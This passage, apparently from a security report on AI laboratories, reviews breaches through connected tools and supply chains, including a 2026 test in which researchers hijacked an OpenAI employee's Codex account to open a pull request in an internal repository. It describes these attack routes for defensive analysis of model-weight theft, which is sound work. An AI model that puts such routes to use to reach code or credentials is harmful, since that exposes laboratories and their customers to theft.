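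Google called the intruder UNC6395 and found no compelling link to any known group. A Telegram channel repeatedly claimed responsibility but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), gave no details to support the claim.

Although Drift was an AI product, none of these accounts describes an intruder deceiving its language model. The stolen tokens would have been just as useful if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. AI matters here mainly because it gives companies a reason to connect more tools, often with wide permissions and from young vendors. The technique soon worked again on Gainsight, another business application. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, intruders began stealing tokens from Gainsight in late October 2025 and used them against an undisclosed number of Salesforce customers.

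### Context AI and Vercel, 2026

The breach at Vercel, the web-hosting company, went further into the victim's own systems. It came through the broad access that an employee had given Context AI's office suite, although Vercel itself was not a customer. The suite, a consumer product launched in June 2025, let AI agents act in a user's other applications. It was separate from the product that Context AI sold to businesses.

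#### What the two companies confirmed

In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down its consumer product. In April, it learned from information Vercel supplied and a further look at its own evidence that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

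According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the intruder used the access gained at Context AI to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder moved into a Vercel environment, then through further systems, and decrypted environment variables belonging to customers who might never have heard of Context AI.

Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back. The intruder read variables without that mark, and Vercel found no evidence of access to the marked ones. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) explains that the protection was off by default, so even a database password counted as "non-sensitive" unless the customer marked it. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately.

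Neither company has explained exactly how the intruder used control of an employee's mailbox and documents to reach Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro suggests several possibilities, including single sign-on, credentials in the employee's mail or files, and another connected tool. For a laboratory, this is the most important gap in the account. If the intruder got in through single sign-on, the weakness was in how Vercel had connected its systems, but if the intruder found a password in a document, a stricter login design might have made little difference.

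Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026. Over the next few days it searched more of its logs and found a few more customer accounts that the intruder had compromised. It also found other compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the April breach or to Vercel's own systems. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket to check the software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. On 16 October, Vercel announced that it had finished its remedial work and closed the incident. Its bulletin still does not give the number of affected customers.

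Trend Micro cites a post by a Vercel customer who received a notice from OpenAI on 10 April that a key had leaked, and who said the key existed only in Vercel. If that is right, at least one stolen credential was in circulation nine days before Vercel announced the breach. This is one person's account, and it does not show that Vercel knew of the breach at the time.

#### Was an infostealer the starting point?

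Many reports on the Vercel breach begin in February, when an infostealer called Lumma infected a Context AI employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) describes a log from that computer. The browsing history showed searches for and downloads of cheats for the online game Roblox. The log included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services, as well as Context AI's support account. Hudson Rock had no other infected Context AI computer in its database and concluded that this infection was the intruder's "highly probable" way in.

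The infection is well supported, but its link to the breach is an inference from timing and opportunity. Hudson Rock can see only the logs it has collected, and its published list of stolen logins includes no AWS credentials, although the break-in that Context AI confirmed was in AWS. Hudson Rock also emphasizes the employee's administrative access to Context AI's account on Vercel. That access would let a thief change Context AI's projects, but both companies describe an attack through a different person's Google account. Hudson Rock sells early warnings of this kind of infection, and it argues that prompt action on the log, which it had held for over a month, would have prevented the whole attack.

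Context AI did not mention an infostealer in its statement of 19 April. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as later saying that the attacker had been active beyond Context AI and that intelligence pointed to malware distributed to find valuable tokens. This makes it more plausible that a computer at Context AI was infected, but does not show that this particular computer was the source.

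Trend Micro first dated the start of the compromise to June 2024, which would have given the intruder 22 months. On 21 April 2026 it corrected the date to February 2026, about two months before the disclosure, and admitted that it had also overstated how many customers' secrets were exposed. Trend Micro lists the February infection as confirmed and cites Context AI's bulletin among its sources, but the 19 April statement supports only the March break-in. The safest chronology therefore starts in March, with February as the likely date of the first infection.

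A smaller disagreement concerns which tool the employee used. Context AI refers to a sign-up for its office suite. The Hacker News (2026) cites the security firm OX Security, which believed that the employee had installed Context AI's browser extension and signed in to it with the work account. Both could be true, since Context AI offered the two together. Another security specialist cited by The Hacker News said that Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March. The extension could obtain its own permission to read a user's Google Drive files.

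#### Who was responsible?

Somebody using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, including source code, internal messages and about 580 employee records. Nobody has publicly verified the seller's claims, but the breach itself is confirmed independently of them. Hudson Rock treated ShinyHunters as the culprit, but The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reported that the group denied involvement. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst who had also worked on the Drift case, thought the seller was probably an impostor.

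Rauch also suspected that AI had considerably sped up the attack, because the intruder moved fast and seemed to know Vercel's systems well. Vercel has not published evidence for this. Trend Micro points out that ordinary scripts can also work quickly. An experienced attacker might also have studied Vercel's public documentation.

CyberScoop observed that Context AI and Vercel each put at least some of the blame on the other. The attack needed weaknesses at both companies. Context AI lost the tokens and took about a month to find out. Vercel allowed an employee to give an outside application broad access, and kept customers' keys where an intruder with internal access could read them.

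### How the cases compare

| Case | First known entry | Credential used | Reach | Time to detection | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Heroku machine account, apparently through an outside integration | Customers' OAuth tokens, then a cloud key found in code | Dozens of organisations' code; npm's cloud storage | 5 days after the token theft | Private code, old user records, some private packages |
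| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Malware on an engineer's laptop | Login cookie | Part of the production systems | 13 days after infection | Customers' keys, tokens and environment variables |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Customers' own accounts | Passwords, mostly from infostealers | About 165 organisations potentially exposed | No single date; some credentials were years old | Customer data |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account | Customers' OAuth tokens | Salesforce data and a few mailboxes; over 700 organisations potentially affected | About 5 months after entry; 12 days after the data theft began | Sales and support records, with credentials among them |
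| Context AI and Vercel, 2026 | Context AI's cloud systems | An employee's OAuth token | Vercel's internal systems | Break-in found in March, token theft in April | Environment variables of a limited group of customers |

In every case except Snowflake, the intruder used a token or cookie, and stronger passwords and a second login step do little to stop that. These cases support the claim that outsiders can obtain connected tools' access even when the target company secures its logins well. The Drift and Vercel breaches support it most directly because the tokens in both came from the vendor of an AI tool.

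The cases also give some support to the harder claim that such access can lead beyond the workspace. At npm, CircleCI and Vercel, the intruder started with code, a laptop or an office account and reached systems that ran the company's service. Twice the next credential was easy to find: a cloud key in npm's code and a machine token in Heroku's archive. A laboratory whose researchers leave keys in repositories would be vulnerable to the same method.

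The Drift breach had a more limited result. Hundreds of companies may have lost data, which the intruder clearly hoped to use to gain further access. But Cloudflare, which published the fullest account of any victim, found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond a support database, which the token opened, and into its infrastructure. The affected companies therefore can't all be counted as examples of a route into production systems.

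Victims often learned about the theft from somebody else. GitHub alerted Heroku, a customer alerted CircleCI, and Vercel gave Context AI the information that led it to discover the token theft. Detection by a third party takes time and depends on the thief doing something conspicuous with the stolen access. Another company might not notice an intruder who only read a laboratory's research documents.

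The accounts are less useful for judging whether someone could remove model weights undetected, because they rarely state how much data intruders took. The Cloudflare export took three minutes, but it contained support tickets, which are text, so its speed doesn't show whether an alarm would catch a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes.

### Failed attempts, unreported breaches and untested barriers

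Nearly all published breaches are cases where the intruder succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how often stolen tokens work. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes a rare failed attempt. Okta, the login company whose 2022 breach RAND cited, was also a Drift customer, and someone tried to use one of the stolen tokens to get into its Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the company found a "short burst of attempts" when it investigated after hearing about the problem at Drift.

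Okta sells login security, so it had a strong incentive to publicise the failed attempts against it. A company in another business might have seen similar attempts and not reported them, or never checked for them. If many others blocked the intruder in the same way, the risk from any one stolen token is lower than it appears from the list of victims. The number of attempts is unknown for Drift, as it was for the attacks that RAND's experts scored.

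Other omissions make the danger look smaller than it is. When Google estimated that the Drift breach had potentially affected more than 700 companies, only 22 had publicly confirmed that they were affected. Some of the rest had probably lost nothing, while others may have told only their customers or regulators, or may not have known. Elastic received no notice and found its exposed mailbox through its own investigation. A less attentive customer could easily have missed the exposure.

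The attackers in publicly known cases are also unlikely to be typical of those a laboratory should fear most. Investigators say the groups behind the Snowflake and Drift thefts wanted money, and the supposed seller of Vercel's data advertised it on a forum. Criminals who extort victims or sell data tend to reveal the theft, but a state that stole a laboratory's training methods would gain nothing by announcing it.

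Such cases, however many there are, cannot show whether a laboratory's internal barriers would have held. Some barriers held at other companies. Mandiant found only limited exploration in Salesloft's main application, even though the intruder had taken Drift's stored tokens, and the "sensitive" variables at Vercel apparently stayed unread. But Vercel had designed its other variables so that people with the right internal access could read them. SL3 rules out that kind of access for model weights, but a laboratory that still keeps copies of weights on ordinary research machines is closer to Vercel's position. Outsiders would need to know whether a laboratory meets this SL3 requirement or still keeps such copies before they could say how far the same intruder would have got.

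## The July 2026 test that reached OpenAI's code through an employee's coding assistant

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a start-up that sells security tools, tested some of these barriers at OpenAI. On 25 July they took over an OpenAI employee's account for Codex, the company's coding agent, and used it to get into an internal code repository. They described the intrusion in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They meant no harm and reported the flaws to OpenAI, but they broke into live systems and had apparently not arranged the test with the company beforehand.

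### From a help forum to internal code

OpenAI has a public forum where developers discuss its products. Discourse, an outside company, supplies the software and hosts the forum. Visitors can log in with their OpenAI accounts, and some OpenAI staff had done so. The researchers suspected that this shared login might provide a way from the forum into more important OpenAI services.

They needed two flaws. The first was a memory error in a third-party image-processing component used by the forum software, which gave them control of the forum. The second was a misconfiguration in OpenAI's own single sign-on. Plumb (2026) writes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that this misconfiguration let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, without any further action by those people. A careful employee with a strong password probably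 could not have prevented the takeover.

Anthropic's Claude models helped the team find and exploit the forum flaw, but the researchers themselves chose the target and found the sign-on flaw, as Trent (2026) points out in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. Trent considers the sign-on flaw the decisive one and cites Hacktron's view that the forum was only an example. An intruder who controlled any other service with the same OpenAI login could have reached the same accounts.

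One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organisation on GitHub. The researchers told Codex to open a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before anyone adds it to the shared version. Trent reports that the request proposed to change only a README, the text file that introduces a project. The researchers then stopped.

They had started examining the forum's image uploads on 23 July, and they say they went from first discovery to repository access in under 72 hours. They gained control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July and opened the change request between 13:30 and 15:30, so getting from the forum to the code took at most ten and a half hours. They sent OpenAI their first report during that time, between 08:00 and 10:00, before they took over the employee's account. They later added the proof and messaged friends at the company. At 22:49, about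 14 hours after the first report and seven hours after the testing stopped, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side. It paid them a $6,500 bounty on 1 September.

At least one press report, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), dates these events to June. That is probably a mistake, because Discourse published its security notice on 28 July, three days after the date Hacktron gives.

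The effort was small by the standards of RAND's threat model. Three people worked for less than three days, while RAND allows a criminal group ten people, several months and $1 million. Trent puts the AI usage fees for Hacktron's whole research campaign, which covered several other companies, at under $3,000. These figures don't account for the researchers' salaries, their considerable skill or the months they had already spent studying AI companies. A beginner could not have done the same for $3,000, but a capable criminal group would have needed far less than RAND's upper limits.

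### What the researchers did and what they could have done

| System | What the researchers did | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Took administrative control | How long they could have kept it |
| ChatGPT and Codex accounts | Took over several employees' accounts | Taking over the account of everyone who had logged in to the forum |
| Internal repository | Opened one change request | Reading or copying the source code |
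| Slack, mail and other connected services | Nothing | Reading whatever an account's owner had connected |
| Weight environment | Nothing | Whether any of these accounts led there |

Press reports differ on how far the team got. CBS News reported in *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* that the researchers retrieved "key data" on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. This probably loosely describes getting into the repository, because the researchers explain that they chose a change request so that they would learn nothing sensitive. Plumb also reports that they read no source code.

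The Wall Street Journal went further, finding that the team could read OpenAI's private software and submit changes to it, according to 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. Deutscher cites the newspaper's unnamed sources as saying that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Neither statement contradicts the researchers, who could have read the code but chose not to.

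There is good evidence that they could have read it. Codex normally has to open an existing file to propose a change to it, and GitHub grants read access to whole repositories. There is less evidence about what they would have found. The newspaper's sources may well be right, since a company whose main product is a model has to keep the code that trains it somewhere. BestHub's *Inside OpenAI*, which appears to be a repost of an insider's account, describes one massive repository, mostly in Python, that holds everything from polished libraries to researchers' improvised notebooks. The source is weak, but its description fits the newspaper's report. If both are correct, one employee's assistant could open the kind of material that RAND calls algorithmic insights.

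The claim about Slack and mail is more speculative. The researchers say they "could theoretically access" these services because people can connect them to ChatGPT and Codex. Li adds Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive to the list. But an intruder can use only the connections that the account's owner has made, and Hacktron demonstrated only the one to GitHub. A Slack connection would probably have been more useful than a mail connection, since BestHub's insider describes a company that communicates almost entirely on Slack.

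Hacktron sells security services and benefits from a dramatic story, so confirmation from OpenAI matters, but OpenAI has said very little in public. Its one substantive comment, reproduced in Hacktron's timeline, is that the bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the payment was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, "not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI did not respond when Plumb asked for comment. It announced on 27 July that the forum was back, so it had probably taken the site offline for repairs.

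Still, OpenAI's conduct supports the main facts. It fixed the sign-on flaw, paid for the finding and asked Hacktron to remove the link to the change request from the published timeline, which suggests that the change request existed. OpenAI has not publicly disputed that the researchers reached the repository, but it has not explained what the repository contains or how many employees' accounts could have been taken over.

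The size of the bounty is a poor measure of how serious the access was. Trent argues that a buyer would have paid far more than $6,500 for a copy of the repository, and cites another commentator's guess of a thousand times as much. Nobody has tested that price, but a laboratory cannot count on bounties of this size to persuade people who are willing to sell what they find to report it instead.

### Why one large repository exposes so much

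Many companies divide their code among separate repositories and decide who can open each one. OpenAI keeps many projects together in a single repository, called a monorepo, which makes it easier to change a shared component and everything that depends on it at the same time. Hacktron's change request was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers a repository's change requests and discussion threads in one sequence, so the repository probably already had more than a million of them.

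The drawback, as Plumb explains, is that GitHub's permissions can restrict an application to certain repositories but cannot hide one folder of a repository from someone who may read the rest. Suppose a laboratory has a billing system and a new method for training models. If each has its own repository, an engineer who works on billing can connect a coding agent to the billing code alone. If both are in a monorepo, the same connection also gives the agent access to the training method, which neither it nor the engineer needs, and an intruder who takes over the engineer's account gets both.

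This weakens the compartments that RAND recommends for research secrets. Giving the fictional Dr Chen a summary protects the training recipe only if she cannot open the original file. She could open it in a monorepo on GitHub unless the laboratory kept the recipe elsewhere or added its own barrier. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI does either.

A coding agent makes the problem worse because it can quickly find the parts of a huge, unfamiliar codebase that matter, which would ordinarily take an intruder a long time. Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that agents can locate important code and settings much faster than an intruder searching by hand. They can do this because their ordinary work involves searching the code and understanding how its parts fit together. Avakian is concerned about accounts that can see an entire monorepo,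 but he does not consider monorepos dangerous in themselves. Most of the remedies he suggests involve giving each agent narrower permissions.

Companies often protect important code with review rules, which may require approval from the people responsible for that code, as well as automatic checks. These rules apply when someone tries to add a change to the shared version. A thief who only wants to read a training method never proposes a change, so no reviewer sees anything. A monorepo with excellent review rules can therefore be well defended against tampering but almost open to theft by anyone with an employee's account.

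Tampering matters too because, as the RAND studies warn, altered code could be a way into the weight environment. Hacktron demonstrated only that the account could propose a change to the repository, though Trent calls this a demonstrated "write path". No published report states that OpenAI's staff accepted the change or that the account could have added it without their approval. Plumb lists other powers that a company should check for in an agent's account, such as altering automated workflows or using stored secrets. Either could matter more than a change to a README, but Hacktron did not report testing them.

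### How far the researchers were from the weights

Neither Hacktron nor the press reported any access to model weights. The test strongly supports the first two premises of the five-step path described earlier, that assistants have access to the workspace and that outsiders can obtain that access. It gives good but indirect support to the third, that the workspace contains research secrets. The fourth premise remains untested at OpenAI because the researchers did not look for credentials that might open other systems. The intruder at npm found a cloud key in private code, and OpenAI's repository may or may not have contained something similar.

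Deutscher raises a more direct possibility, reporting that the flawed sign-on system also manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems. If so, a similar mistake elsewhere in that system could be very serious. But one sign-on system can apply different rules to different services, and Hacktron showed only that this misconfiguration gave access to ChatGPT and Codex accounts. A laboratory that followed RAND's recommendations would also still have extra checks protecting the weights.

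The case is also an imperfect example of a third-party integration. Codex belongs to OpenAI, so no outside AI vendor held or lost the employee's access. The outside companies were Discourse, through whose forum the researchers got in, and GitHub, which hosted the code and did nothing wrong. A laboratory that used another company's coding agent would not have had this exact flaw, which arose because OpenAI provided the login for both its forum and its assistant. It would instead have depended on the vendor's security, as Vercel did with Context AI. In either case, an intruder who controlled the assistant's account could use its connection to the code.

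It is harder to judge what a hostile intruder would have achieved. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, emphasises that the researchers did nothing damaging with their access. They also reported the flaw to OpenAI on the day they got in, so the 14 hours measure how quickly the company repairs a reported flaw. A thief would not have reported it and might have kept access for days or weeks.

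Some evidence suggests that early detection was unlikely. Trent reports that, according to Hacktron, Shopify was the only company in the wider campaign to notice anything, even though the team had sent thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them. Li counts the OpenAI test as part of that campaign. However, Discourse hosted the forum, so the first chance to detect the test fell largely to Discourse. Whether OpenAI's own monitoring detected the account takeovers is unknown.

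In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes defences that ought to help. He says the company's models sort almost all of its initial security alerts before a person sees them, and search continuously for misconfigurations, accounts with too many privileges and unintended links between systems. The sign-on flaw was a misconfiguration that created an unintended link between a public forum and employees' accounts, and the public evidence suggests that Hacktron found it rather than OpenAI's models.

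## Other disclosed incidents at AI laboratories and their suppliers

Hacktron's researchers chose not to read the code they could open, but other outsiders have taken internal discussions, credentials and customer records from AI laboratories or their suppliers. Most of these intruders got in through a supplier or a tampered software package. No published account traces any of the thefts to a stolen assistant connection. The incidents mainly show what laboratories keep in exposed places and how much they tell the public after a loss.

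### The 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, relies on two anonymous people who knew about the incident. They said the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, and that the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This staff forum was separate from the public one that Hacktron entered three years later. Neither OpenAI nor the press has explained how the 2023 intruder got in, so it is unclear whether a connected tool played a part.

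OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but this was the company's own judgement, as they did not inform the FBI. The public found out in July 2024.

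OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro published *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, though the spokesperson quoted by The Star did not deny it. ITPro adds that the intruder is not believed to have obtained training data, algorithms or results. This is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, unless it means that the intruder took conversations about the work, not the files themselves. A few messages between colleagues may still convey the main idea of a new technique.

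The intrusion also caused a dispute inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager there, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, officially for leaking other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. His argument applies even if the 2023 intruder was a private individual, because a state's hackers probably could have read the forum too.

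This is the public case closest to the theft of research secrets that RAND's experts describe. An outsider got into a leading laboratory's workspace and took information about its models, apparently without needing further access. The intruder did not reach the weights, but it is not known whether they tried.

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI and Mistral

Most software includes packages, ready-made components that other people maintain and that computers often download automatically. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version and wait for companies to install it. OpenAI installed such malicious versions twice in the spring of 2026.

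The first compromised component was Axios, which programs use to communicate over the web. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week and that experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers. On 31 March, OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. Signing attaches a certificate that lets a computer check who made an application. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

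OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, because of the order in which the steps ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. It blamed a misconfigured process that did not require an exact version of the outside software or a waiting period before new packages could be used. A waiting period helps because others often detect malicious packages within hours. OpenAI announced these findings on 10 April, when it had to ask Mac users to update their apps.

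OpenAI then sped up rolling out waiting periods and other protections across the company, but had not finished when the next attack came in May. This attack used TanStack, another common package, to deliver a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm compromised more than 160 packages, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions. Two OpenAI employees' devices did not yet have the new settings, which would have blocked the download.

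According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the malware got into a limited number of internal code repositories that the two employees could open. The malware took some credentials but, the company says, no other information or code. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions and changed every credential in those repositories. Because the repositories also held signing certificates for its apps, it had to replace certificates for the second time in two months.

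OpenAI says in its notice that it "confirmed" that only credentials left the repositories. It says only that its analysis "has not identified" any later misuse of those credentials. The second assurance matters more but is weaker, because it depends on OpenAI having good records for every system the credentials could open. The notice does not list those systems.

OpenAI's own account shows that a leading laboratory had usable credentials in its code in May 2026, as npm had in 2022, but not that any of them gave access to the environment holding the model weights. A signing certificate can make a forged app look real, but it does not give access to a server. The notice also refers to several repositories, so OpenAI evidently kept at least some of its code outside the monorepo that Hacktron reached ten weeks later.

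As far as OpenAI has said, neither incident involved an AI integration. But coding agents work on the same devices and in the same repositories, so an agent that installs packages for its user would be exposed to the same malware and would need the same waiting period.

The worm also hit Mistral AI, a French laboratory, where it spread to software meant for customers. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says the attack involved one developer's device and led to the publication of tampered versions of Mistral's own packages for connecting programs to its models. Some of these versions did not work, but one could steal credentials from the computers of people who installed it. The tampered versions were available for roughly three hours. Mistral reported no impact on its infrastructure and closed its investigation on 14 May.

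The attackers claimed much more. A group called TeamPCP offered 450 Mistral repositories for sale at about $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes the material as about five gigabytes of source code, including code for training and fine-tuning models. Mistral confirmed a breach but not what data it involved. Even if the claim is accurate, the files are too small to include the weights of a large model:

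5 billion bytes ÷ 2 bytes per parameter = 2.5 billion parameters.

Five gigabytes can hold about 2.5 billion model parameters at 16 bits each, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. But five gigabytes of code could contain a good part of a laboratory's methods. The low price may mean that the sellers doubted the data's value, or only that few buyers could use stolen research.

Later in May, TeamPCP also offered to sell code stolen from GitHub. Sophos, a security company, reports that a tampered code editor extension had collected passwords and tokens, which the thief used to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's own private repositories. GitHub noticed on 19 May and changed its critical secrets that day. This theft is closer to an attack through a connected AI assistant than the two package attacks at OpenAI were, because many coding assistants are themselves editor extensions and run where the same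 kinds of tokens are stored.

### Mixpanel and Mercor

Laboratories also lose data they have given to other companies. OpenAI, for example, had Mixpanel analyse how people used the website where developers manage their accounts. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an intruder had exported some of its data, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected records on 25 November. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day.

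The records contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and browser details. OpenAI says they included no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, and that the intruder did not enter OpenAI's systems. The company first described those affected as API users, then clarified on 19 December that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to the help centre. It stopped using Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its suppliers.

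The main danger from such records is phishing, because a criminal who knows that someone has an OpenAI account can write a more convincing fake message. The records offered no direct way into the laboratory. Calling this an "OpenAI breach" would be defensible, because OpenAI had chosen to send the data to Mixpanel, but the incident provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI protects its research secrets or model weights.

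The breach of Mercor is more serious for laboratories. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its contractors need to know what a laboratory wants its models to learn and how it judges answers. Such a supplier can therefore hold several competitors' research secrets.

The intruders got in through LiteLLM, an open-source package that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the May worm, first attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. On 27 March 2026 the group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials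 wherever they ran.

The versions were online for about 40 minutes. That sounds brief, but The Next Web gives LiteLLM 97 million downloads a month. At an even rate, that makes:

97 million downloads ÷ 43,200 minutes in a month × 40 minutes ≈ 90,000 downloads.

Many of those computers would have requested an older, safe version, so the number of infections was probably much lower. The estimate still makes Mercor's description of itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected more plausible (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

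Mercor has confirmed the breach but has said little about what it lost. Lapsus$, a gang that extorts companies with stolen data, claimed to have as much as four terabytes. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims. The Next Web presents the four terabytes as something Mercor itself found, but attributes its breakdown of the data to court filings and the hackers. That breakdown includes 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

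The volume of data is a poor guide to what laboratories lost, even if the hackers' figure is right. Three-quarters of it would be recordings and documents about job seekers. This is serious for them, and Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counts at least seven class actions within weeks. But a laboratory would worry more about a ten-page guide to grading answers, which would be a tiny part of the total.

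#### Did the thieves get training methods?

The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the Mercor breach may have exposed how the company's customers select data, what instructions they give to data labelers, and parts of their training strategies. Bindley adds that the data allegedly included screenshots of workers' computers, which could show a customer's instructions if a worker had them open. No laboratory has publicly confirmed that it lost such material, and Mercor has neither confirmed nor ruled it out.

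Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, which is the best indirect evidence that more than job interviews leaked. But a pause is also an ordinary precaution when a supplier cannot yet say what it has lost. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said Meta was investigating. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

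This incident has the closest technical link to AI integrations because it involved LiteLLM, a package that connects other software to AI models and so often runs where the keys for those connections are stored. As in the Drift breach, the intruders did not need to deceive a model.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Information from the Mercor breach may have helped a different group of outsiders gain access to an Anthropic model a few weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

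The group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined these credentials with details from the Mercor breach to find the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the details concerned Anthropic's past practices and that the group used them to guess the model's location.

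Bloomberg reported the link to Mercor based on documents and one anonymous source, but it is unconfirmed. The reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but the demonstration doesn't show how the group found it. The same source made the unconfirmed claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. This is compatible with everything Bloomberg reported, because people can use a model through a contractor's account without entering the laboratory's own systems.

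Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone copied the model's weights, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that the group "leaked" the model. The group presumably used the model on computers under Anthropic's control, so the company could cut off the group's access. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes David Lindner, a security chief at another company, who inferred from the group's success that China must already have had access. This is a guess, but it draws on the reasonable point that thousands of people at the 40 or so approved organisations could probably use the model, and that each of them was a possible way in.

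The group reportedly avoided using Mythos for hacking because its members did not want to be noticed. If so, Anthropic may have been monitoring for dangerous requests more than for unfamiliar users. A laboratory would have similar trouble detecting an intruder who used a stolen assistant connection only to read data.

If the reported link is right, the sequence began with an attack on a security scanner, which gave TeamPCP the credentials for LiteLLM. The compromise of LiteLLM led to the breach of Mercor, and data from Mercor helped a group of hobbyists find Anthropic's most closely guarded model. Anthropic would have had no direct dealings with the scanner or LiteLLM and could not have prevented those breaches, but it could have ensured that unauthorized people could not use the model even if they knew where it was.

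The incident would have mattered less a few years earlier. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that someone else owning the company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. Less than two years later, Anthropic was limiting access to a model because of the harm it might do.

### Sorting the incidents

| Incident | Kind of loss | Closeness to an AI integration | How the public learned |
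|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Research secrets | Unknown, as is the entry point | Press report, over a year later |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Customers' personal data | Distant: web analytics | OpenAI's notice |
| Axios at OpenAI, March 2026 | Possibly a signing certificate | Distant: a general software package | OpenAI's notice |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Personal data; possibly research secrets | Fairly close: a package that connects software to AI services | Mercor's confirmation and the attackers' claims |
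| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorised use of a model | Indirect: a contractor's account | Press report |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | Credentials | Indirect: devices and code that coding agents also use | OpenAI's notice |
| TanStack at Mistral, May 2026 | Tampered packages; research code, if the attackers' claim is true | Indirect, as at OpenAI | Mistral's advisory and the attackers' offer |

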